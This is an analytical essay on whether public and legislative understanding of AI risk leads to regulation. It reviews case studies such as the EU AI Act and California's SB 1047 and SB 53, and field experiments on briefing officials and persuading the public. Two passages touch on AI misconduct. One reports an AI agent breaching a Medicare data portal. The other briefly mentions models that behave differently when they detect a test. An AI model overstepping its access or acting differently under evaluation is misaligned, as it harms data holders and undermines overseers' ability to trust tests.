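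This kind of evidence can show that one group regularly moves before another, but it cannot rule out that both react to the same news and congressional offices are slower. Schiff acknowledges that the models leave out elections and focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw attention to a problem. People who use #AI in their tweets are also unrepresentative of the public, and many probably work in technology. Tweets by members of Congress are also weak evidence of how they will vote.

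The finding on ethics does not prove that Congress ignores the public's moral concerns. The estimated effect was about two-thirds as large as the one for innovation, and with only 413 congressional tweets about ethics, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Over the three years, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Legislators must have got much of their interest in ethics elsewhere, perhaps from journalists, researchers or advocacy groups. This is some evidence that officials can take up a risk before the wider public does.

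Research on other policy topics suggests that legislators respond more to committed party supporters than to the general public. Schiff cites an earlier study of 100 topics in which Congress followed attentive party supporters but not the general public. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports a similar pattern among state legislators, who have passed most American AI laws. In 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, they followed the concerns of politically engaged partisans in their own states and of members of Congress. Local media had a more moderate influence, and presidents and national news outlets had no substantial influence. A campaign for a state law might therefore achieve more by reaching a few thousand committed party supporters than by advertising nationally.

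### Five attempts to regulate AI

Five well-known measures include examples of every combination of public attention and legal outcome. Sorting them by attention takes some judgement, because no pollster tracked public awareness of all five.

| | Binding rule | No binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher public attention** | EU AI Act (agreed in 2023, in force from 2024) | California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) |
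| **Lower public attention** | US chip export controls (2022); California's SB 53 (2025) | UK AI bill (promised in 2024, stalled) |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots cannot have prompted the proposal. Public attention was much higher by the time negotiators agreed on the text, and it may have helped the Act pass. But this attention did not stop the EU from later delaying some requirements and trimming others, after companies and several governments complained about the burden. Few voters follow a regulation's compliance dates, which gives organised interests an advantage at that stage.

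The US Commerce Department announced its controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. It used powers that Congress had already granted, so it didn't need a new vote in Congress or public awareness of the issue. The officials who wrote the rule must have understood something about chips and AI, but they were worried more about China's military than about the dangers of the technology itself, so the controls could fairly be called security policy rather than AI regulation.

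California offers the most useful comparison because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two AI bills and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on both. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them. The bill drew in celebrities and prominent scientists, and technology companies fiercely opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

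A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. There was less public argument about this bill. In between, a group of experts he had convened published recommendations emphasising transparency, and Wiener drew on them. Public opinion on AI had changed little since the previous year, but the proposal was very different. This is close to the process Kingdon described, in which specialists soften an idea until the person who has to approve it finds it acceptable. Someone who thinks only liability will make companies careful could also call the outcome a defeat.

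The British government said in July 2024 that it would set requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The bill to do this has stalled despite public support for a regulator and ControlAI's success with parliamentarians. Neither has been enough without a government willing to give it parliamentary time.

These cases rule out the literal claim that all regulation requires public understanding. SB 53 is the clearest counterexample, since it directly addresses dangers from frontier AI and there is no sign that most Californians knew what was in it. The cases do not settle whether good regulation requires public understanding, because people who disagree about SB 1047 also disagree about which of the two California bills was better.

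The weaker claim that understanding makes regulation more likely holds up, but it needs to specify whose understanding. For each measure that became binding, a few officials or legislators knew enough to write a workable rule. Wider public concern probably helped the EU Act but did not save SB 1047. Five selected cases cannot show how large either effect is, and a fuller list would include many bills that failed unnoticed outside the legislature.

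### Do events teach more than campaigns?

People might learn about AI risk mostly from events, in which case campaigns would deserve little of the credit. The obvious example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. US local officials were more supportive of AI regulation after the release than before, and the release also affected the content of the EU AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. EU governments had started to discuss such rules before ChatGPT came out, but the rules became much harder to leave out once millions of people were using one of these models.

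The launch of ChatGPT showed people what AI could do more than what could go wrong. Reports in 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots drew attention to the harms. In late August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI over his death. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories like this one appeared, and then rose. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low through the 2023 statement on extinction risk, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the British government's summit at Bletchley Park.

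This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from campaigners who want to talk about children and jobs instead of extinction. Search data usually shows popularity relative to the busiest period, so "close to zero" may only mean low compared with the peak. Other AI news in those weeks could have contributed to the rise. People can also worry about extinction without searching for the phrase.

The legal response fits Kingdon's account better than the idea that an event simply produces a law. In October 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Legislators had introduced the bill in January, after an earlier death in Florida had led to a lawsuit, so they already had a bill to vote on when the August news came.

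The public and officials may not hear about an AI incident until long after it happens. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules. Laws that require companies to report incidents, as SB 53 does, affect how much people can learn from future incidents, so this kind of regulation has to come before the understanding.

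Officials also choose which events to learn from. Schiff (2023) examined 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Most of the events and statistics in them concerned economic benefits or rivalry with other countries, and very few concerned ethical or social harm, although journalists had already reported many such harms, including biased software in courts and hiring. The documents often mentioned ethics in their general aims but then recommended research funding, better access to data and more technical training. They also called for public participation, but most of their concrete recommendations gave the work to experts from government or industry.

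An event usually needs someone to explain it, which is part of what campaigns do, so it is hard to say whether events or campaigns matter more. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with a policy outcome since 1945, but the count doesn't include groups that tried and failed, or show how many succeeded only because a disaster happened at the right time. Based on the AI cases, I think events raise attention faster than any campaign has, while campaigns have more influence over which remedy is available when people start paying attention.

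Governments can pass a law after a death or a data breach, but nobody would be left to pass one after human extinction. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has to persuade governments by argument, or hope that smaller accidents come first and that officials see the connection.

### When the parties understand the same risk differently

Legislators can share a concern about AI and still disagree about what to do, because regulating it also raises older questions about business and the size of government. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The response rate was about 2 percent, and respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, at 65 percent of the sample versus 54 percent of all state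 legislators.

Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65 percent of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. But while 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, only 38 percent of Republicans did. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry. The parties also disagreed about particular uses of AI, such as policing, where 51 percent of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. A briefing on the risks would do little to settle the disagreement over formal regulation, since both sides already accept that the risks are serious.

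The researchers also followed four state measures that became law. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican legislator proposed rules for software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill at first required proof that the software was free from bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to prevent, so the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept one for public access to how the software works. The bill then passed unanimously. The director of the American Bail Coalition had helped draft it. The coalition represents companies that insure bail, which would lose business if courts released more people on the advice of an algorithm.

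In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, but a group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report the race of applicants they rejected or hired. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes the following year. Six academics supported it, its sponsors had combined policing and schools in one bill, and the companies that sold the technology were poorly organised.

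Jacobson and colleagues conclude that agreement is easier while a problem stays vague or seems new, and harder once someone connects it to a subject that the parties already fight about. They studied only bills that passed, so they could not tell whether vagueness also causes bills to fail. If they are right, greater understanding can make a bill harder to pass, because a legislator who learns exactly who is harmed, and which companies would have to pay to prevent it, may discover that she is against it.

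Congress has since divided more clearly along party lines. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. The news site NOTUS later sorted 256 members of Congress by their statements and bills. It classed nearly 70 percent of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats as generally critical, with fewer than 15 percent of each party on the opposite side. The journalist who did the sorting calls the method subjective. Some narrower measures still pass almost unanimously. For example, the House approved a law against fake intimate images by 409 votes to 2.

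The Democrats are less settled than those figures suggest. When NOTUS asked members whether it had classified them correctly, anxious aides called to say that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats moved to the mixed category. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to have its member listed as very positive.

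## Does giving officials information change what they do?

Field experiments can test whether information changes what officials do. Researchers choose at random which officials receive information in their normal jobs, so any later difference between those who received it and those who did not comes from the information or from chance. A record of which laws passed and how people felt at the time cannot show whether a briefing changed an official's mind, and officials who attend briefings may already care more about the subject than those who do not.

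In some of the experiments that several teams have run, giving officials information changed what they did, mostly when the action was easy and few people objected to it. The one large experiment on legislators and AI policy measured clicks on links and interest in a webinar.

### Persuading mayors to send tax reminders

The best evidence that research can change a policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,818 mayors who went to a national convention in late 2016, shortly before their terms began. The researchers randomly invited 881 of them to an optional 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. An instructor described letters that remind people to pay their taxes, showed a template, and presented the results of trials in other countries. The main result presented was a 12 percent improvement in tax compliance.

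The session drew 37.9 percent of the invited mayors. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and asked whether they sent reminders. In the uninvited group, 32 percent did. A mayor's attendance raised the municipality's chance of sending reminders by about 10 percentage points.

Most of the invited mayors stayed away, however, so the invitation itself had a smaller average effect. Researchers call the average effect on everyone who was offered something, including those who did not take it up, the intention-to-treat effect:

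Intention-to-treat effect = share who attended × effect of attending ≈ 0.379 × 10 points ≈ 3.8 points

If an organisation invited 1,000 similar mayors, about 379 would attend. About 320 of the municipalities would send reminders without any invitation, and inviting the mayors would add about 38. A funder estimating what a programme of briefings will achieve needs the figure of 38, because it accounts for the many officials who will ignore the invitation.

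Hjort and colleagues did this calculation in reverse. They measured the difference in outcomes between invited and uninvited municipalities and divided it by the difference in attendance. They could not just compare mayors who attended with mayors who didn't, because those who attended were younger and more likely to have a degree. Their method assumes that an invitation has no effect on mayors who don't attend. This is nearly true, but the team later emailed a summary to invited mayors who had stayed away, and a few opened it.

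The estimated effect of attending is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points. The interviewers recorded what officials told them and did not inspect the letters. But finance staff, who had less reason than the mayors to please the organisers, gave answers implying almost the same effect. The session had no detectable effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, which suggests that it did more than make mayors keener to collect taxes.

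This experiment doesn't show whether the research findings persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that recommending the letters without any evidence might have worked as well. They also picked a policy that was likely to succeed. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money for the mayor to spend and provoke little political opposition, and Brazilian mayors have wide powers to act on their own.

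The team ran a separate experiment on whether officials change their beliefs when they see research. In 2017 and 2018 it recruited 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, during breaks at conferences. Each official estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The officials also received 100 tickets each in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn the result of a real study. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36.

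After seeing a result, officials moved on average about 30 percent of the way from their own estimate towards it. About a quarter did not move at all. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed what they already thought. An official's new estimate can be written as a weighted average, where w is the weight on the study:

New estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

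Under simple assumptions, the weight a perfectly rational official gives a study relative to their prior beliefs, w/(1 − w), is proportional to the number of participants. A study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but the ratio was only 1.8 times as high. Officials therefore took account of study size, but less than they should have under these assumptions. They may have trusted the small study too much, the large one too little, or both.

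Officials who came to think better of the programme also offered more lottery tickets for practical advice on how to run such a programme. This links belief to action, but only within half an hour and only for an action that meant giving up some tickets.

### Cities that did not act on their own trials

Officials can have excellent evidence and not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. In each trial, a city department tested a new version of a letter or online message, such as one asking drivers to pay overdue fines.

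City staff had helped design the messages, tested them on their own residents and dealt with any political objections beforehand, so conditions for using the research were very good. Yet when the researchers contacted the departments two to six years after the trials, cities had adopted the new version in only 27 percent of cases.

| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New version did worse | 25% |
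| New version did better, but the difference was not statistically significant | 25% |
| New version did significantly better | 30% |
| City had no similar message before the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |
| City was already sending a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |

Cities were hardly more likely to adopt a message that had worked than one that had failed. They did adopt 38 percent of the messages in the top third by effect size and 17 percent of those in the bottom third, but with so few trials this gap could be due to chance. Evidence may still have mattered somewhat, but far less than whether the city was already sending a similar message.

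DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference to organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep its existing routines. When a city already sent a letter, somebody had the job of sending it, and only the wording had to change. But if the trial had introduced the letter, somebody had to take on the job after the trial ended. In most cases nobody did, so the city sent no letter.

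Money does not seem to explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities are run do not seem to explain it either, because the gap also appeared between trials in the same city. Cities did not randomly choose which trials would use an existing letter, so some unmeasured difference could still be partly responsible. But the gap was 55 percentage points, whereas academics and behavioural specialists had predicted only 11.

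The researchers also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages. Employees said the most helpful thing would be for their leaders to make adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders last. This suggests that sending officials better reports may not do much to change policy.

The 27 percent is the share of tested messages that these cities adopted, while the 10 points in Brazil is the extra adoption that a session caused, so the two figures don't conflict. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had more influence on municipalities that were already sending taxpayers some kind of message. They caution that another model could explain the same data. If their reading is right, information about what works is most useful to an organisation that only has to adjust something it already does.

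### Matching researchers with members of Congress

Legislators can use research without adopting any particular policy. Scholars distinguish three uses: conceptual use changes how someone thinks about an issue, instrumental use directly informs a decision, and tactical use justifies or attacks an existing proposal. Suppose a legislator reads a paper about AI models that behave differently when they detect a test. She uses it conceptually if it changes her idea of what testing can achieve, instrumentally if she rewrites the testing clause of her bill because of it, and tactically if she had already decided to support the bill and quotes the paper in a debate.

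In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues report what they call the first experiment on whether organised outreach can change how Congress uses research. In 2019 they randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme or to a control group that received publicly available research materials. In the programme, an adviser asked each office's staff what they needed to know about child and family policy, then introduced them to researchers in that field, whom the programme had trained to work with legislators.

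About six months later, staff in the programme's offices valued conceptual use of research 7 percent more highly than staff in the control offices. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much they valued instrumental or tactical use. These results come from survey questions about whether such uses are valuable, so they do not show how often staff used research in these ways.

The team's analysis of bills provides some evidence about behaviour. In the first six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them mentioned research. Crowley and colleagues report that 23 percent more of the programme's offices than of the control offices introduced a bill that did so. The programme made no difference to whether an office introduced a child and family bill at all, so it seems to have changed how offices wrote bills. However, a bill could qualify by calling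 for a new study as well as by citing an old one, and a sponsor could do either by adding one sentence without changing the rest of the bill.

The 226 researchers in the trial were also randomly assigned, either to the programme or to conventional training alone. Those in the programme maintained their contact with policymakers over the months, while those with only conventional training had less. This may matter for AI because many people who understand the technology have never dealt with a legislature.

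The work was funded by the private William T. Grant Foundation, the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (a US government agency) and Pennsylvania State University. The staff and academics who ran the programme also evaluated it. This doesn't make the results wrong, but the case for the programme would be stronger if an independent team repeated the trial and examined whether the research changed what the bills would do.

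### Briefing legislators about real bills

Cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly signs on to someone else's bill, is a more direct sign of support for a law. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used it to measure the effect of briefings in an unnamed US state. The experiment covered 76 of the 99 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help military veterans. Zelizer randomly chose four of the bills for each legislator. An aide to the legislature's bipartisan veterans' caucus then briefed the legislator one-on-one on those four, with a one-page handout for each bill that described the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost.

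Every legislator agreed to a meeting. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is a relative increase of more than 60 percent, and amounts to about 16 additional signatures from 304 briefings.

Zelizer tested whether the aide had simply reminded legislators that the bills existed. Every legislator would presumably have heard of the bills that reached a vote, so Zelizer looked at those separately. The effect was about the same for them (5.8 points) as for the rest (5.2 points). This suggests that legislators learned something from the briefings, though it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as gratitude to the aide.

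Briefings could also reduce support. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error when the aide discussed it with legislators, and its sponsor corrected it afterwards. Among legislators not briefed on the bill, about 78 percent became cosponsors and 93 percent voted for it. Both shares were about 16 percentage points lower among those who were briefed. The result is tentative because Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact and only around 20 legislators had heard about it from the aide. Even so, campaigners may lose support for a bill by helping legislators understand it better.

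The briefings mostly influenced legislators who were already inclined to agree with the bill's sponsor. Zelizer estimated this inclination from how often a legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with little in common with the sponsor, the briefings made almost no difference. Among those with an average level of agreement, they raised cosponsorship from about 5 to 11 percent. Because these legislators already differed before the experiment, this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall effect.

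In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer explains that legislators who shared an office with someone who had received a briefing also changed their behaviour. The same programme describes research on Congress by the political scientist Christian Fong. When members joined a new committee in the middle of a term, the colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. Informing one legislator may therefore influence several votes, and an experiment that treats the legislator's colleagues as uninformed will underestimate the briefing's effect.

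The aide worked for the legislature and told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. Most people who want to inform politicians about AI can't present themselves as neutral insiders in this way. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested how much the source matters, using another set of veterans' bills in the same lower house in 2016. Some legislators heard from the aide, and others heard the same information from a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' interests and knew many legislators personally.

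Legislators were over 10 percentage points more likely to cosponsor bills that the aide had explained. But the aide happened to get more of the popular bills, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 4 points. The campaigner had no measurable effect, even though he met 22 of his 24 legislators. That gives campaigners a reason for caution, but the experiment offered only 96 chances to cosponsor (24 legislators with four bills each), so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the aide's.

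Three further experiments took place in a better-staffed legislature in another state. Lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators at a time with facts about higher education funding and asked them to post their support on Twitter. In the first two experiments, everyone received this request, and a random selection also received a one-page research report. Over the two years combined, 2.4 percent of legislators who never got the report posted their support, compared with 3.2 percent of those who got it once and 1.2 percent of those who got it twice. In the last experiment, nobody posted anything.

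A tweet is an unusual goal for a lobbyist, and a legislator might agree with an email without saying so in public. Camp and colleagues also note that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while a bill is being drafted. They cite another experiment in which lobbyists won legislators' public support by talking to their staff over dinner, but not by talking to them in the capitol building, so the meal may have mattered more than the policy expertise.

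### Emails to legislators about AI

In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). More than 7,300 offices received one of six versions of the email at random. Each version contained expert information with a fact sheet, a story, or, as a control, only background on the think tank, and was framed around either technological competition between countries or the ethics of AI. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

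All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar. An office counted as engaged if somebody clicked on the fact sheet or story, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, a difference too small to conclude that stories work better. The ethical frame did as well as the competitive one. Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in their later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that this was true regardless of party.

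These increases are relative, so their practical importance depends on what share of offices responded to the control email, which is not in the paper's abstract. A 34 percent increase would mean 17 more engaged offices for every 1,000 emails if that share was 5 percent, and 68 more if it was 20 percent. Legislators' offices probably ignore most unsolicited emails about AI, judging by the 2 percent response to the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, although answering a survey takes more effort than a click.

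The comparison with the control email also favours the other versions, because the control offered a link to the think tank's website while the others offered something to read about AI. A busy aide may well prefer an article about a wrongful arrest to an organisation's description of itself. The experiment is therefore better for comparing kinds of content than for measuring how much each achieves.

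Clicking on a link also takes much less commitment than voting for a bill. An aide might open a fact sheet because the legislator supports regulation, because the legislator opposes it and wants to know the other side's arguments, or because a constituent has asked about facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff did not test whether the offices that engaged went on to introduce bills or vote differently. Their results are still useful because they show which emails offices engage with, and officials can't learn from an email they never open.

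Legislative offices were more likely to engage with the information if their state had not yet legislated on AI. They were also more likely to engage if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff point out that legislatures with few resources probably have the least access to information, so some of the offices that most needed it may have been among those less likely to engage.

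Stories may not always help. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes trials of emails to legislators about substance use. Staff clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender told a story about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. When the sender told someone else's story, engagement did not improve and sometimes fell. Robert Williams's arrest was also someone else's story, but using it in emails about AI did not seem to put legislators off. The subjects and emails differed in too many ways to say why the results did. A campaigner who has worked at an AI company would probably do well to mention it, and an organisation could easily test this with its own mailing list.

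In a later experiment, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024, *AI Education as State Capacity*) randomly selected elite Pakistani bureaucrats for training in AI. DellaVigna and colleagues list an earlier version of the study in their review, and describe it as covering 301 deputy ministers and measuring their support for using AI in policy. The researchers' plan, registered before they published any results, included government records of policy outcomes (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer 2021, *Training Policymakers in AI*). The training is a more intensive treatment than an email, but the study's question is almost the reverse of the one that campaigners for AI regulation ask. An official can learn a lot about AI and become keener to use it, while remaining undecided about whether to restrict the companies that make it.

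### From tax letters to AI laws

The experiments with the clearest effects involved decisions that had few downsides for officials. A Brazilian mayor who sends reminder letters gets more revenue. A state legislator who cosponsors a veterans' bill pleases some voters and offends almost nobody. Only one of the 16 bills in Zelizer's experiment received any votes against it, and he doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous and divisive law. A strict AI law would require large companies to pay for tests or delay products, and they would lobby against it. A legislator who fully understood the risk could still decide not to support the law because of that opposition.

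Support was often not enough to pass even the veterans' bills. Ten of the 16 never reached a vote in the lower house, usually because of their cost to the state. A mayor can act alone on a good briefing, but a legislator needs a majority of colleagues and often a governor's signature. If briefings won over 5 percent of the members of a 100-seat chamber, a bill would gain about five votes, enough to change the result of a close vote but not most others.

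Information about AI risk is also less settled than what the mayors received. They heard about several trials that measured the effect of the same letter on tax payments. Nobody can give a legislator a comparable figure for how much a testing requirement would reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system, so she has to weigh arguments and forecasts from experts who disagree. In the Brazilian beliefs experiment, officials updated their beliefs less than a third of the way towards a concrete result that no one present disputed, so a contested forecast would probably not shift them further.

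AI bills are also longer. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a draft federal framework for frontier models from June 2026 ran to nearly 270 pages, and legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year. An aide could use a single sheet of paper to explain a change to veterans' scholarships in a few minutes. The same method might work for one clause of an AI bill, but not the whole text.

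Some of the findings probably do apply to AI policy. Organisational inertia affects more than tax letters, and it suggests that governments will find it easier to add AI to an existing process than to create a new regulator. The US chip export controls of 2022 fit this pattern because officials used powers they already had. Having a trusted source may matter here too. An aide who works for the legislature has an advantage in trust that a group like ControlAI cannot easily match, however accurate its briefings are.

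The finding about like-minded legislators is harder to apply. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans agreed about AI's risks but not about formal regulation. If Republicans who oppose such regulation respond to a briefing on a regulatory bill as unsympathetic legislators did in Zelizer's experiment, the briefing will add supporters mainly among Democrats without reducing the opposition.

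A large experiment could settle much of this by briefing randomly chosen legislators on contested AI bills and recording how they vote. If half the legislators would support a bill without a briefing and 55 percent would with one, researchers would need roughly 1,600 individual votes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A 99-seat chamber would have to hold more than 30 contested roll calls to produce that many. In practice the researchers would need even more, because each legislator tends to vote similarly from one bill to the next. With so many AI bills before the states, a group working in several legislatures could collect enough votes over a few years.

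A campaign group can't meet every legislator in its first month, so it could draw lots to decide whom to meet first, then compare their votes with those of legislators still waiting. Campaigners who believe that lives are at stake may not want to leave any legislator uninformed for the sake of a study, and this way they would still meet everyone. Drawing lots between offices would be better than drawing lots between individual legislators, because people in the same office share what they learn.

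## Does telling the public about AI risk change minds?

Telling people about AI risk changes some of their survey answers, usually modestly, and in one experiment the change was still there days later. There is much less evidence that it changes how people vote, whether they contact a legislator or how highly they rank the issue. Campaigners also disagree about which risks to talk about, and the message tests they cite don't resolve the disagreement, partly because some compare messages only with one another.

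### The information deficit model

Many campaigns rely on what researchers call the information deficit model, which assumes that people reject a scientific view or policy mainly because they lack facts, so supplying the facts will change their minds. ControlAI's claim that awareness is the bottleneck is close to this model, although the group also gives people actions to take.

Science communication researchers came to doubt the model because people base their opinions not only on facts but also on whom they trust, what their friends and party think, and how the subject makes them feel. On climate change and Covid vaccines, many people discounted what experts told them and followed their party. People can also accept evidence that suits them and find fault with the rest, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If people treat AI this way, warnings will mostly convince those who are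 already worried.

Knowing about a policy and supporting it can also have different causes. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Awareness of the EU's rules was related to an interest in AI and a habit of looking for information about it. Support for legal requirements was related more to people's politics and to whether they thought the EU's rules were adequate. These are correlations, and the model assumed that attitudes to regulation do not influence how much people read or hear about AI, so it could not have shown that people who want regulation look for information.

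The deficit model might work better for AI than for climate change, because AI is a newer issue. Research on energy policy suggests that people judge information more on its substance before politicians have taken clear sides.

### Changing views of AI for a few days

In February 2023, Yotam Margalit's team tested whether people would accept information about AI that went against their existing views. They hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and 1,502 completed the study. Each worker read eight comments by experts and rated how positive or negative they were. The team randomly assigned workers to read mostly positive comments about AI, mostly negative ones, or, as a placebo, comments about fashion trends. Since rating the comments was the job, the workers had to pay attention to them.

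Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers whether governments should use algorithms instead of officials to make various decisions. Those who had read positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion readers to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who had read negative comments were 8 points less likely. These were some of the larger effects. Across all the decisions, the positive comments moved opinion by only about 0.04 points on a standardised scale, and neither kind of comment had much effect on views about parole or restraining orders.

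Workers who began as sceptics became more favourable to AI after reading positive comments, and supporters became less favourable after reading negative ones. Motivated reasoning would have produced the opposite pattern. The positive comments had a stronger effect overall, and the negative ones barely changed the views of people who were already sceptical. This suggests that reassurance from AI companies would work at least as well as campaigners' warnings to the public.

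The team also told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a person had. Those who were told it was an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on using AI in government did not change. People may not draw political conclusions from their own experience of AI unless somebody makes the connection for them.

Only 15 percent of these workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Republicans and Democrats held similar views. In King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, Margalit calls the chance to build a coalition across party lines "perhaps only a temporary one". That chance may already be passing. *UK Compass*, a report that draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that the British public has made up its mind about AI and mostly wants protection from it. The experiment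 also measured views on whether governments should use AI, which is a different question from whether they should restrict the companies that build it.

### An evening at Harvard

An event at Harvard University in March 2026 came closer to what campaigners do. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

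Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher probability | Gave a lower probability | Average change |
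|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain why the newcomers changed theirs more. The newcomers may have done so because the arguments were new to them, or because they did not yet know the best replies. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

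The survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who found the talk eye-opening might have decided in hindsight that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two researchers was the speaker whose arguments it assessed. Some people may also have raised their answers because they had just listened for an hour to someone who wanted them to.

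This was an unusual audience too. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. The event raised the audience's figure to 96 percent and the share who strongly agreed from 73 to 85 percent. Nobody surveyed the audience again, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

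### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do harm even when they persuade people. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to discuss catastrophic risks in public, quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". These critics worry that fear of a future catastrophe will take up limited public attention that might have gone to biased software or fake images.

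Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI risk changes people's minds. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one with Americans and Britons. Some participants, chosen at random, read five news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, each with a short opening text. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups.

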